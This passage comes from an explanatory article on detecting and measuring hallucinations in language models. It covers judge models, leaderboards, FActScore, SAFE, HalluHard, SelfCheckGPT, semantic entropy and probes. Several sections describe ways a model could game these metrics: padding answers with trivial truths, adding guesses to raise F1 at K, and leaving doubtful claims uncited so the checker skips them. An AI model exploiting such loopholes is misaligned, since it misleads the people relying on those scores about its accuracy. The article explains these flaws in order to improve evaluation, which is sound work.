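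Some evaluators avoid the padding problem by failing the whole answer if any claim fails. Langfuse's *Hallucination detection for LLM apps*, a guide from a company that makes monitoring software, recommends this, with the judge listing the failed claims for a person to review. Under this rule, both judges would fail the library summary. If the model had stopped after statement 3, the lenient judge would pass the summary and the strict one would still fail it.

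*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) proposes a system that links each claim to the evidence for or against it. Other detectors only highlight suspicious words or give a score, which doesn't show a reviewer where to look. The links are useful when the source is long, such as a forty-page contract.

### How often the checkers agree with people

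Tamber and colleagues compared many of these checkers with human labels on four sets of summaries. One set came from systems that predate ChatGPT, and the other three from language models. They ran each checker on whole summaries and on individual claims that Llama-3.3 had extracted. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over the four sets, where guessing would score 50%. For the three judge models at the bottom, the whole-summary figure is the better of two prompts, and the claim figure uses the RAGAS prompt.

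| Checker | Parameters | Whole summary | Claim by claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 355 million | 58.3% | 65.2% |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 355 million | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 65.8% | 67.1% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.3 | 70 billion | 74.4% | 72.3% |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | undisclosed | 76.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 77.4% | 73.0% |

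Splitting a summary into claims helps small checkers but hurts large ones. For all three judge models, even the weaker of the two whole-summary prompts beat the RAGAS prompt, which checks claims separately. Splitting can remove a claim's context, and for a strong judge this perhaps outweighs the benefit. The reason to split with a strong judge is then mostly to give reviewers a list of claims. These judge models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are probably better. Small checkers remain in use because they need little compute. HHEM-2.1-Open has 110 million parameters and outscores some judge models with 7 or 8 billion.

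*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of the four sets, is deliberately hard. It started from summaries that Vectara had already collected and looked for articles on which five popular detectors disagreed most. Eleven annotators then labelled 750 summaries, one from each of ten language models for each of 75 passages. The best detector, RAGAS with GPT-4o, reached a balanced accuracy of 62.3%, and most of the others were close to 50%. For most detectors, most of the errors were hallucinations that they labelled as consistent.

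These figures are easy to misread, because when five detectors split three to two on a summary, two or three of them are wrong. A collection of such summaries therefore pushes their average accuracy towards 50%, however accurate they are on other summaries. FaithBench provides good evidence that some summaries are still hard to judge, but little evidence about detectors' accuracy on ordinary summaries.

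Tamber and colleagues built its successor, FaithJudge, on the same annotations. The judge model receives the article, the new summary, and the other nine summaries of that article with the human annotators' marks on them. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0%, from 68.8% with the best prompt without annotated examples. It caught 322 of the 396 summaries with clear, unwelcome hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. But FaithJudge works only on articles for which people have already annotated several summaries. The large improvement justifies that work for a fixed benchmark, but the method can't be used on new documents in live use.

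The detector in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also missed many hallucinated answers, 203 in all. Its flags were still informative, since annotators had marked 80.8% of the flagged answers as hallucinated, compared with 34.9% of the whole test set. The study then used several automatic judges to count the errors that remained after repair, but the judges agreed poorly with one another.

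### The leaderboards

Two public leaderboards apply these checkers to new models, and Vectara's is the simpler. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine and sport, and a commercial version of HHEM scores the summaries. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, so it is a response-level rate. It excludes articles that the model declined to summarise, and the leaderboard separately reports the share of articles that the model summarised.

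When Vectara introduced this set of articles, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. The much more capable Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. In the May 2026 standings, which CodingFleet reproduced, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 still had a lower rate (9.8%) than the larger and newer Claude Opus 4.7 (12.0%).

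A stronger model is probably no worse at reading, but it may score worse on Vectara's leaderboard because it connects facts despite the prompt's instruction, "Do not infer". A summary that includes statements 2 and 3 of the library example breaks that instruction without misinforming anyone. HHEM returns one number per summary, so the leaderboard can't distinguish forbidden inferences from invented facts. A low hallucination rate is good evidence that a model stays close to the text, which some users want, but weaker evidence that it makes fewer serious mistakes.

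FACTS Grounding, from Google, covers more kinds of request. For *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people write 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request for a summary, an explanation or a rewrite. A response counts as accurate only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. Because models tend to rate their own output higher, three judge models from different companies mark each response, and the score is the average of their verdicts. The judges also disqualify evasive answers, even faithful ones, such as replying that a company "faced challenges" when asked why its revenue fell.

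Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts for each judge on 402 human-labelled responses, about 13% of them ungrounded. With the prompt chosen for each judge, GPT-4o caught 68% of the ungrounded responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 44%. These percentages are rough because they rest on only fifty or sixty ungrounded responses. The prompt mattered more than the judge. GPT-4o caught 82% with one prompt, but it also wrongly rejected 39% of the grounded responses. With another prompt, it caught under 2%.

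The current version uses new judges, which *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes as significantly improved. In the paper's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%), while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. Google makes both the benchmark and the Gemini models, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking.

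Gemini 3 Pro therefore failed 31% of the time on FACTS Grounding and 13.6% on Vectara's leaderboard. The two figures measure different things, because FACTS Grounding counts evasive answers as failures, asks for longer and more varied responses, and uses different judges. Neither is a general hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro, so a reader who wants to know how it will behave on insurance claims will have to test it on them.

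### Long sources and scattered evidence

Statement 2 of the library example got a low score because no single sentence gives the length of the closure. Sentence B gives the start and sentence C gives the end. Any method that keeps only the best match will miss support spread over several places and flag a sound claim. Larger chunks are more likely to contain both pieces, but small classifiers get worse as the premise grows, as Faujdar and Kadvani found at 3,200 characters. Split support is more common in retrieval-augmented generation, because an answer may combine passages from different documents. A judge model that reads everything at once can in principle put the pieces together, which is a strong reason to use one here even if it costs more.

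Detectors that read the whole source at once can still do worse when the source is long. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares the free HHEM-2.1-Open with the commercial HHEM-2.3 on sources of different lengths. On interview transcripts under 4,608 characters, the free model caught 53% of hallucinations, but on longer ones it caught only 33%. Its balanced accuracy fell from 71.6% to 62.6%, while the commercial model's stayed at about 78%. The comparison is an advertisement for Vectara's paid product, but it also includes evidence that length is not the only factor. On meeting transcripts, both models did better with longer sources, and the free one rose from 63.4% to 78.6%.

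The longest sources in that comparison are also far shorter than the longest on Vectara's leaderboard, which run to 32,000 tokens, or well over 100,000 characters of English. Vectara reports that hallucination rates rise with article length. Models may well make more mistakes on long articles, but a checker that can't find the supporting sentence in a long text would produce the same trend. Human labels on a sample of the longest articles would distinguish between the two explanations.

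A checker can also fail because it doesn't have the whole source. Langfuse's evaluators, for example, receive only the data stored with the step they are scoring. If the software stored the retrieved passages with an earlier step, the evaluator has nothing to compare the answer with and may flag claims that the passages support.

### Inference and disagreement

Statement 3 shows how a checker can wrongly flag a correct inference. Langfuse's guide includes a short program that flags any number in an answer that doesn't appear in the source. In the library summary, it would flag the charity's correct figure of £500,000 but pass the council's incorrect figure of £1.4 million, because 1.4 appears in sentence D. Langfuse expects such false alarms and uses the program only to decide which answers a judge model should read. A judge model can do the subtraction, but whether it accepts the result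 depends on its instructions, just as GPT-5.4's verdicts depended on the labelling rule in its prompt. FACTS Grounding mostly avoids this problem because its makers removed requests that needed mathematics or complex reasoning.

FaithBench gives such claims their own label. Annotators could mark an addition as "benign" if common knowledge or logic supported it and a reader would accept or welcome it, and as "questionable" if people might reasonably disagree about whether it was a hallucination. They marked all other unsupported content as "unwanted".

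The results depend heavily on which labels are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 48% of its FaithBench summaries, which tied it for third place among the ten models. Including questionable and benign additions raised its rate to 83% and moved it down to seventh. The same change raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate from 44% to 61% but moved it up from second place to first.

Annotators disagree about where these lines fall. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows more than two annotators. Alpha was 0.749 for summaries that were either consistent or unwanted, and fell to 0.582 when questionable cases formed a separate class and benign ones counted as consistent. These figures reflect agreement after the annotators had discussed their differences. When they worked alone, agreement was sometimes no better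 than chance, although most were specialists in detecting hallucinations.

FaithJudge does no better on these cases. It flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries and 38 of the 67 questionable ones, so its verdict on a borderline summary is close to chance. A stronger judge model alone won't fix this, because there is no settled human answer for it to match.

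## Checking claims against evidence found afterwards

People usually ask a model a question without supplying a document that contains the answer, so an evaluator has no source to check the reply against. The evaluator can still search for evidence after the model replies. This can reveal factual errors as well as faithfulness errors, but a failed search can make a true claim look false.

### From an answer to a score

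Suppose someone asks a model for a short life of Marie Curie and gets this reply:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband and Henri Becquerel. Eight years later she won another, in Chemistry. She died in Paris in 1934. Her life remains an inspiration.

The reply has one mistake. Curie died in a sanatorium in the French Alps, not in Paris.

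A checking program usually starts by having a language model split the reply into claims. "She died in Paris in 1934" becomes two claims, so that the correct year and the wrong place can be checked separately. The whole reply yields eight claims. The model then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. A search for "she won another" would find nothing useful, so the sentence about the later prize becomes "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry". Next, the program drops claims that evidence can't settle, such as opinions and advice. Here that removes the remark about inspiration and leaves seven claims.

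For each remaining claim, the program retrieves passages from the open web or from a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. A judge model, or an entailment classifier like those used on summaries, then checks whether the passages support the claim. The reply's score is the share of claims that have support, which here is six of seven, or 86%.

### FActScore and SAFE

Sewon Min and colleagues popularised this procedure with *FActScore* (2023), which tested models on biographies and used Wikipedia as evidence. If $A_y$ is the set of claims in an answer $y$, and $C$ is the collection of evidence, the answer's score is

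$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } A_y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{|A_y|}$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts that it answers, so refusals don't lower it.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, lists three assumptions behind the score. There must be no debate about whether the evidence supports a claim, all claims must be equally important, and the pieces of evidence must not conflict or overlap. Equal importance is the least realistic assumption, because a wrong dose in a medical answer lowers the score as much as a wrong publication year.

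People originally checked the biographies, at about $4 each. Min and colleagues then built an automatic checker whose scores were within two percentage points of the human ones, and ran it on 6,500 biographies that would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because the models they used are long obsolete. The two-point gap is also between averages over many claims, so true claims that the checker rejected could cancel out false ones that it accepted.

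In 2024, Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues at Google built the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which checks claims against web search results instead of Wikipedia. They used it to score answers to LongFact, a set of prompts for long, detailed answers on 38 topics. For each claim, GPT-3.5 writes a Google query, then uses the results to write the next one. After five rounds, it classifies the claim as supported by the results or not.

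SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims from the FActScore biographies. The Google team examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76 of them. This is only limited evidence that SAFE checks claims better than people do, because the annotators had worked from Wikipedia while SAFE and the Google team could search the whole web. SAFE was wrong in the other 24 cases, which corresponds to about 7% of all the claims, not counting any mistakes it shared with the annotators. It cost $0.19 per answer, about a twentieth of the price of human checking. These figures are out of date because SAFE used GPT-3.5, which much better judge models have since replaced.

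*FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia search to save money, and reports that this made very little difference. The number of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's count, and the number of unsupported claims had a correlation of 0.82. "Very little" understates the difference, because the weaker correlation is for unsupported claims, which are the ones a hallucination rate counts. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a consistent bias, since a checker that found exactly twice as many errors as SAFE in every answer would have a correlation of 1.

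More recent systems are designed to avoid unnecessary work. Checking the seven Curie claims separately, with five searches each, takes 35 searches, although one good biography would settle them all. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims, stores evidence for reuse, and searches only when the judge model isn't confident enough to decide without it. This saves money, but a verdict without a search relies on what the model learned in training, which can be wrong. *ElementCheck* (2026) starts with whole sentences and splits only the complicated ones, on the grounds that splitting everything adds errors. It also provides 5,020 human-checked sentences from 380 answers for testing such systems. OpenAI uses a grader with web access to check its own models' answers.

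### Precision and F1 at K

Factual precision is the share of claims that have support. On its own, it rewards a model for saying little. The reply "Marie Curie was a scientist" scores 100%, which is higher than the score of the much more useful seven-claim reply. A model can also raise its precision by adding trivial truths, just as padding raised the library summary's faithfulness score.

The obvious remedy is to measure recall as well, meaning the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes. But that requires a list of the relevant facts, which is a gold answer in all but name. LongFact's designers used a number instead. They chose a value $K$ for how many supported claims a reader would want, and gave full recall to any answer that reached it. For an answer with $n$ claims, of which $S$ have support, the formulas are

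$$P = \frac{S}{n} \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

The score is zero if no claim has support. With $K = 20$, three invented answers score as follows.

| Supported claims | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1 at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 15 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 8 of 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The answer with 15 supported claims now scores higher than the one with four, as most readers would probably want. But the answer in the bottom row also scores higher than the four-claim answer, at 0.40 compared with 0.33, although it contains twelve false claims and the four-claim answer contains none. It could be the four-claim answer with sixteen guesses added, four of which happened to be right.

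When $S$ is at most $K$, F1 at K simplifies to $2S/(n+K)$. If an answer has fewer than $K$ supported claims, adding another raises the expected score whenever the chance that the new claim is true exceeds half the current score. An answer that scores 0.75 therefore gains from any extra claim that is more than 37.5% likely to be true. F1 at K corrects the reward for brevity but rewards guessing, the same fault that Kalai and colleagues found in tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Reporting precision and the number of supported claims separately is safer.

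The score also depends heavily on $K$. In the LongFact results that Bang and colleagues cite, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0% at $K = 64$ and 66.4% at $K = 178$. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8%, but its F1 at $K = 64$ was 73.5% because its answers contained fewer supported claims.

### Where the errors come from

Current models split simple answers into claims well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One misstated the answer, and 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text. The sample was small, and most of the answers were about people, places and scientific topics. Such answers are easier to split than arguments.

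A split can be accurate but too coarse. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found in an error analysis that the checker tended to accept a compound claim when the evidence supported only part of it. If the splitter left "Marie Curie died in Paris in 1934" whole, the checker might accept it based on a page that confirms only the year, and the reply would score 6/6 instead of 6/7.

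It is harder to say whether the search or the judge causes more of the remaining errors. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traced the evidence for each claim through a checking system. When the evidence was easy to find, a single search retrieved all of it for 226 of 228 claims, and 56 of the 62 errors on such claims occurred even though the judge had all the evidence. The pattern changed when the system had to search the full document collections. In 37 errors, the collection didn't contain the evidence, and in another 28 the search missed it. Only 20 errors occurred after the search had found all the evidence, which for one of the three datasets was defined as the pages that human fact-checkers had cited. Those pages may not have been sufficient.

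The open web is probably more like the full collections, so missing evidence is likely to matter more there than poor judgement. The same study also tested four more elaborate ways of controlling the search, including an agent that chose its own tools. They used two to nine times as many model calls and didn't improve accuracy.

Checkers sometimes miss evidence because they don't read the full page. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that SAFE checks claims against only the short extracts that Google displays. It can reject a true claim because the proof is in a table or footnote further down the page, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous.

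The checker may also find a page that is wrong. This may be one of the more serious weaknesses of the method, but nobody seems to have measured how often it happens. Language models learn from the web, so a popular misconception can appear both in a model's answer and in the pages the checker finds, which can lead the checker to accept a wrong answer. An out-of-date page can make the checker reject a correct answer, just as an out-of-date gold answer does.

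FActScore and SAFE count a claim as unsupported whether the evidence contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are false, and the checker rejects all of them but also fails to find support for 10% of the true ones. It will report 14.5% of claims as unsupported, nearly three times the real error rate. If a better model makes false claims only 1% of the time, the reported figure falls to 10.9%, a drop of about a quarter when the real error rate has fallen by four-fifths. The simplest precaution is to record "contradicted" and "not found" separately, as RefChecker does. The real error rate then usually lies between the share of contradicted claims and the two shares combined.

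### HalluHard

HalluHard is a benchmark from EPFL, a Swiss university, and its partners. Fan and colleagues built it because earlier tests had become too easy. OpenAI's GPT-5 models, for instance, can reach a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact without searching the web. HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The research questions come from papers published up to 2023, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000, so the test covers both obscure and famous work.

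Another language model plays the user and asks two natural follow-up questions based on the conversation so far, so each conversation has three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. In the published results, the checker takes up to five claims from each answer in 100 conversations per subject, or at most 1,500 claims per subject. For programming, a judge model instead reads the whole answer and fails it if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. It reads the whole answer because a search for an isolated function call may find nothing if the answer itself defined the function.

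For the other three subjects, the judge looks for the cited work and then checks whether that work supports the claim. In each round of searching, it gets five candidate sources and can open about two web pages and one PDF. It stops when it has enough evidence or after five rounds. The program then selects up to about 1,500 words of the most relevant text for the verdict. If that text isn't enough to decide, a model that can browse the web takes over.

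A claim counts as a hallucination if either its citation or its content fails the check. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but stated that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation passes because the paper exists, but the content fails because SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time.

Under HalluHard's instructions for legal claims, a claim fails if any detail of its citation is wrong, such as the year or page, or if the cited work only partially supports it. A true statement therefore counts as a hallucination if its citation is faulty, and a false one can pass if the cited work makes the same claim. This makes HalluHard closer to a test of faithfulness to the sources the model chose than of factual accuracy.

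The table gives hallucination rates for some of the models in the February 2026 paper. The rates are shares of claims, except in programming, where they are shares of answers.

| Model | Research | Medical | Legal | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 75.3% | 74.0% | 33.5% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 52.6% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
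| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 85.6% | 44.8% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 29.6% | 29.2% | 33.0% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.1% | 85.9% | 46.0% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.9% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 62.5% | 79.5% |

Gemini with web search has no result because the judge couldn't open the links it returned. Newer models have replaced all of these models, so the ranking is less useful than the pattern. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* summarises the results of the two models with web search as "~30%", which is about right for Claude but too low for GPT-5.2. The average is also odd because it mixes claim-level and response-level rates.

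Web search helped greatly with research and medical questions, but GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse with it on legal questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with it on programming. On research questions, search reduced the share of claims with invented or incorrect citations from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. Even with search, the cited work still didn't support 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims and 29.5% of Claude's.

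Fan and colleagues suggest that the models' choice of sources explains this gap. Claude more often cited encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open from the search results. If so, Claude's rate is lower partly because it cited easier sources, and a researcher might still prefer the papers.

More capable models generally hallucinated less, unlike on Vectara's leaderboard. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions was 46.4% without reasoning before answering. With reasoning, it was 28.8% at the lowest effort setting, 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the highest. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting.

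Hallucination rates also rose during conversations in the three subjects that required citations. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.2 gave 166 incorrect references in its first answers to research questions and repeated 34 of them later. The explanation is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.5, which repeated only 10 of 256. Rates fell during programming conversations, perhaps because the follow-up questions were narrower.

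A separate test used 350 short questions, some about obscure real things and others about invented ones. Models were more likely to decline a question about a made-up painting or paper than one about a real but little-known one, apparently because they have just enough information about the real ones to guess.

The evidence that HalluHard's judge is accurate is encouraging but limited. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The table shows how often their agreed labels matched the labels from the judge, from SAFE, and from an OpenAI model with web search.

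| Comparison | Does the citation check out? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with people | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with people | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with people | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge beat SAFE by about seven claims and the OpenAI model by about four when deciding whether a source supports a claim, but differences this small could easily be luck in a sample of this size. Its lower cost is a firmer advantage, at about a third of the OpenAI model's. The comparison doesn't cover legal or medical claims, and the agreement figures aren't corrected for chance.

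HalluHard measures precision without recall. Fan and colleagues argue that taking a fixed number of claims from each answer reduces the advantage of short answers. This does stop long answers from dominating the average, but a model that makes five safe claims will still score better than one that makes the same five and fifteen riskier ones. The checker also considers only cited claims, so a model could avoid scrutiny by leaving its doubtful claims uncited.

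### Whether the evidence is a reference

Checking claims against retrieved passages works even on questions that no one has asked before, which is the main practical reason for wanting to do without gold answers. That justifies calling the method reference-free, as long as the evaluator also states what the evidence was, for example by reporting that 86% of claims have support in Wikipedia rather than that 86% are true. Müller and colleagues disagree with the label because the retrieved passages are themselves a reference. They have a point, since a wrong web page can lead to a wrong verdict just as a wrong gold answer can.

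The timing still matters because a checker usually bases its search on the claim itself. A search for "Marie Curie died Paris 1934" will favour pages containing all of those words, and many exist because she lived and worked in Paris for decades. A careless judge might mistake one of them for support. Someone writing a gold answer would ask where she died without suggesting a place, and a checker could reduce the bias by doing the same.

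Comparisons are also harder to repeat than with gold answers. With web search, different models' claims may be checked against different evidence, and the same claim may get a different verdict a year later. Bang and colleagues therefore use a fixed set of sources for their own benchmark, although they consider web search well suited to checking answers against current information. An evaluator who searches the web can save the retrieved passages so that other people can check the verdicts, but those passages may not cover the next model's claims.

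Retrieved evidence also does not show what an answer left out, and F1 at K only counts supported claims. With $K = 20$, a reply that listed twenty true facts about Curie's childhood but mentioned neither of her Nobel Prizes would get a perfect score.

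## Using the model's own consistency and internal signals

An evaluator without source documents, retrieved evidence or gold answers can still ask the model the same question several times. The model should repeat a fact it has learned well, but details it invents should change between attempts, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. Many detectors rely on this premise. It holds often enough to be useful, but it fails when a model repeats the same mistake or when a question has many good answers.

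### Checking an answer against fresh samples

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates the premise with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives a high probability to "footballer", because Messi appears often in its training text. After "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability over many occupations and picks one more or less at random, so it will probably pick a different one if it starts again.

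SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of an answer by checking it against other answers to the same prompt. It first generates the original answer at temperature 0, then samples 20 more at temperature 1. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At 0 there is almost none, and at 1 the model's own probabilities are unchanged. A judge model then checks whether each of the 20 samples supports each sentence of the original answer. A sentence's score is the share of samples that don't support it, so a sentence supported by only 5 of the 20 scores 0.75.

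Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Its chance level, unlike AUROC's, depends on how common the target is.

| Method | Finding sentences with errors | Finding accurate sentences |
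|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities (average) | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| Rarest word among the samples | 85.6 | 58.5 |
| Samples with an entailment classifier | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| Samples with a judge model | 93.4 | 67.1 |

The 93.4 is less impressive than it looks because random scores already get 73.0. Many of the passages were also entirely invented, which makes their errors easy to find. When Manakul and colleagues left those passages out and looked only for seriously wrong sentences, the judge model's score fell to 53.2, against 29.7 for random scores. The word-counting method did surprisingly well for how little compute it needs. It only looks for whichever word in a sentence occurs least often in the samples.

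Checking against evidence, when it is available, still works better than checking consistency. The judge model's scores for whole passages correlated at 0.78 with human scores when it used the 20 samples, and at 0.86 when it used the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead.

Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues (2025), in *HalluCounter*, argue that comparing answers only with one another misses how well they fit the question. Their method also compares each answer with the question, and a trained classifier uses both comparisons to produce a verdict, a confidence score and a choice of the best answer. They report that it beats earlier methods by a significant margin, with an average confidence above 90%, though this figure measures the classifier's confidence in its verdicts rather than their accuracy. Unlike SelfCheckGPT, their method needs training examples, and they acknowledge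 in the limitations section that it is computationally heavy.

### Semantic entropy

"Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. If a model gives all three answers, a method that measures variation in wording will rate the model as uncertain. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by grouping the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary.

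Their program samples ten answers to a question. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question, and an answer that matches no existing group starts a new one. If $p_c$ is the share of samples in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose the question is "Where did Marie Curie die?", and the correct answer is the French Alps.

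| Ten invented answers | Group sizes | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Paris six times, the French Alps three times, Warsaw once | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| Ten different places | 1 each | 2.30 |
| Paris ten times | 10 | 0 |

For the top row, the sum is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The bottom row shows an error the method cannot detect, because the model repeats a misconception and gets the same score as if it had been right every time.

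Semantic entropy gives each question a single score, which applies to every sampled answer. In the top row, "Paris" and "the French Alps" both get 0.90, so a correct answer can get a bad score because of the other samples. SelfCheckGPT gives the two answers different scores, but here it would rate "Paris" as more reliable because six samples support it.

The formula above is the "discrete" version, which needs only the text of the answers. The standard version also uses the probability of each sampled answer, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well. They tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions and six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping and 0.698 for P(True), which prompts the model with its sampled answers and the question of whether its main answer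 is true.

Although the method doesn't use gold answers, the 0.790 figure depends on them. Valjakka and colleagues point out that GPT-4 labelled each sentence-length answer according to whether it meant the same as the gold answer, without separately checking whether it was true.

Longer answers need more steps because two accurate versions can differ. For example, one biography may go from birth to family and another from birth to career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore break the biography into claims and have a language model write questions that each claim would answer. For "She died in Paris", one question is "Where did Marie Curie die?" The original model answers each question three more times. The method then computes the entropy over the three new answers and the original claim. If two of the four name Paris and two name the French Alps, the entropy is 0.69. On 150 hand-labelled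 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

### Signals from a single answer

Sampling ten or twenty answers is expensive, and the model's probabilities for the tokens of one answer are already there for free. For a sentence of $J$ tokens with probabilities $p_j$, Manakul and colleagues compute two scores:

$$\text{average} = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \ln p_j \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_j\,(-\ln p_j)$$

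Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability. In one invented four-token sentence, the tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and in another they all have a probability of 0.5. The average negative log-probabilities are almost equal, at 0.65 and 0.69, but the maximums are 2.30 and 0.69. A wrong year in an otherwise routine sentence may well produce the first pattern, which only the maximum clearly distinguishes from the second. In the SelfCheckGPT tests, the maximum was better at finding errors in general (87.5 against 83.2), but the average was slightly better at finding serious errors in partly accurate passages.

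A low probability can also just mean that the model could have phrased the sentence in several ways. And the probabilities have to come from the model that wrote the answer. When Manakul and colleagues used the average probability from another model, LLaMA, to check GPT-3's passages, the method scored 75.4, hardly above the 73.0 for random guessing.

Probes go further inside. For each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which later layers use to choose the next token. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

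$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ and $b$ are weights fixed during training, and $\sigma$ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers collect answers that they have labelled right or wrong and adjust the weights until $p$ is high for the wrong ones. After that it needs only one weighted sum per token. A probe therefore runs without gold answers, but it usually needs labels to train, and someone has to get those from gold answers, people or retrieved evidence.

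Researchers disagree about which internal signals to use and how complex the classifier should be. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes small neural networks instead of linear probes, which miss more complex patterns. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) uses attention weights, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, because a model's outputs can look equally confident whether they are errors or reliable knowledge.

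More fundamentally, a probe may learn quirks of its training questions. The activation classifier that Farquhar and colleagues trained reached an average AUROC of 0.687 and did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a linear probe without labelling any answers as right or wrong. They sample ten answers to each training question, compute the semantic entropy of those answers, and split the questions into high- and low-entropy groups. The probe learns to predict a question's group from one hidden state. Once trained, it needs no extra samples.

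On the kinds of questions they were trained on, these probes did about as well as probes trained on correctness. On a dataset left out of training, their AUROC was higher than that of the correctness probes by 8 to 11 points for short answers and by 2 to 6 points for sentence-length ones. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to find in a hidden state than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model. The probes still did worse than semantic entropy computed from real samples. Since they learn to predict entropy, they presumably also fail to detect misconceptions that the model repeats consistently.

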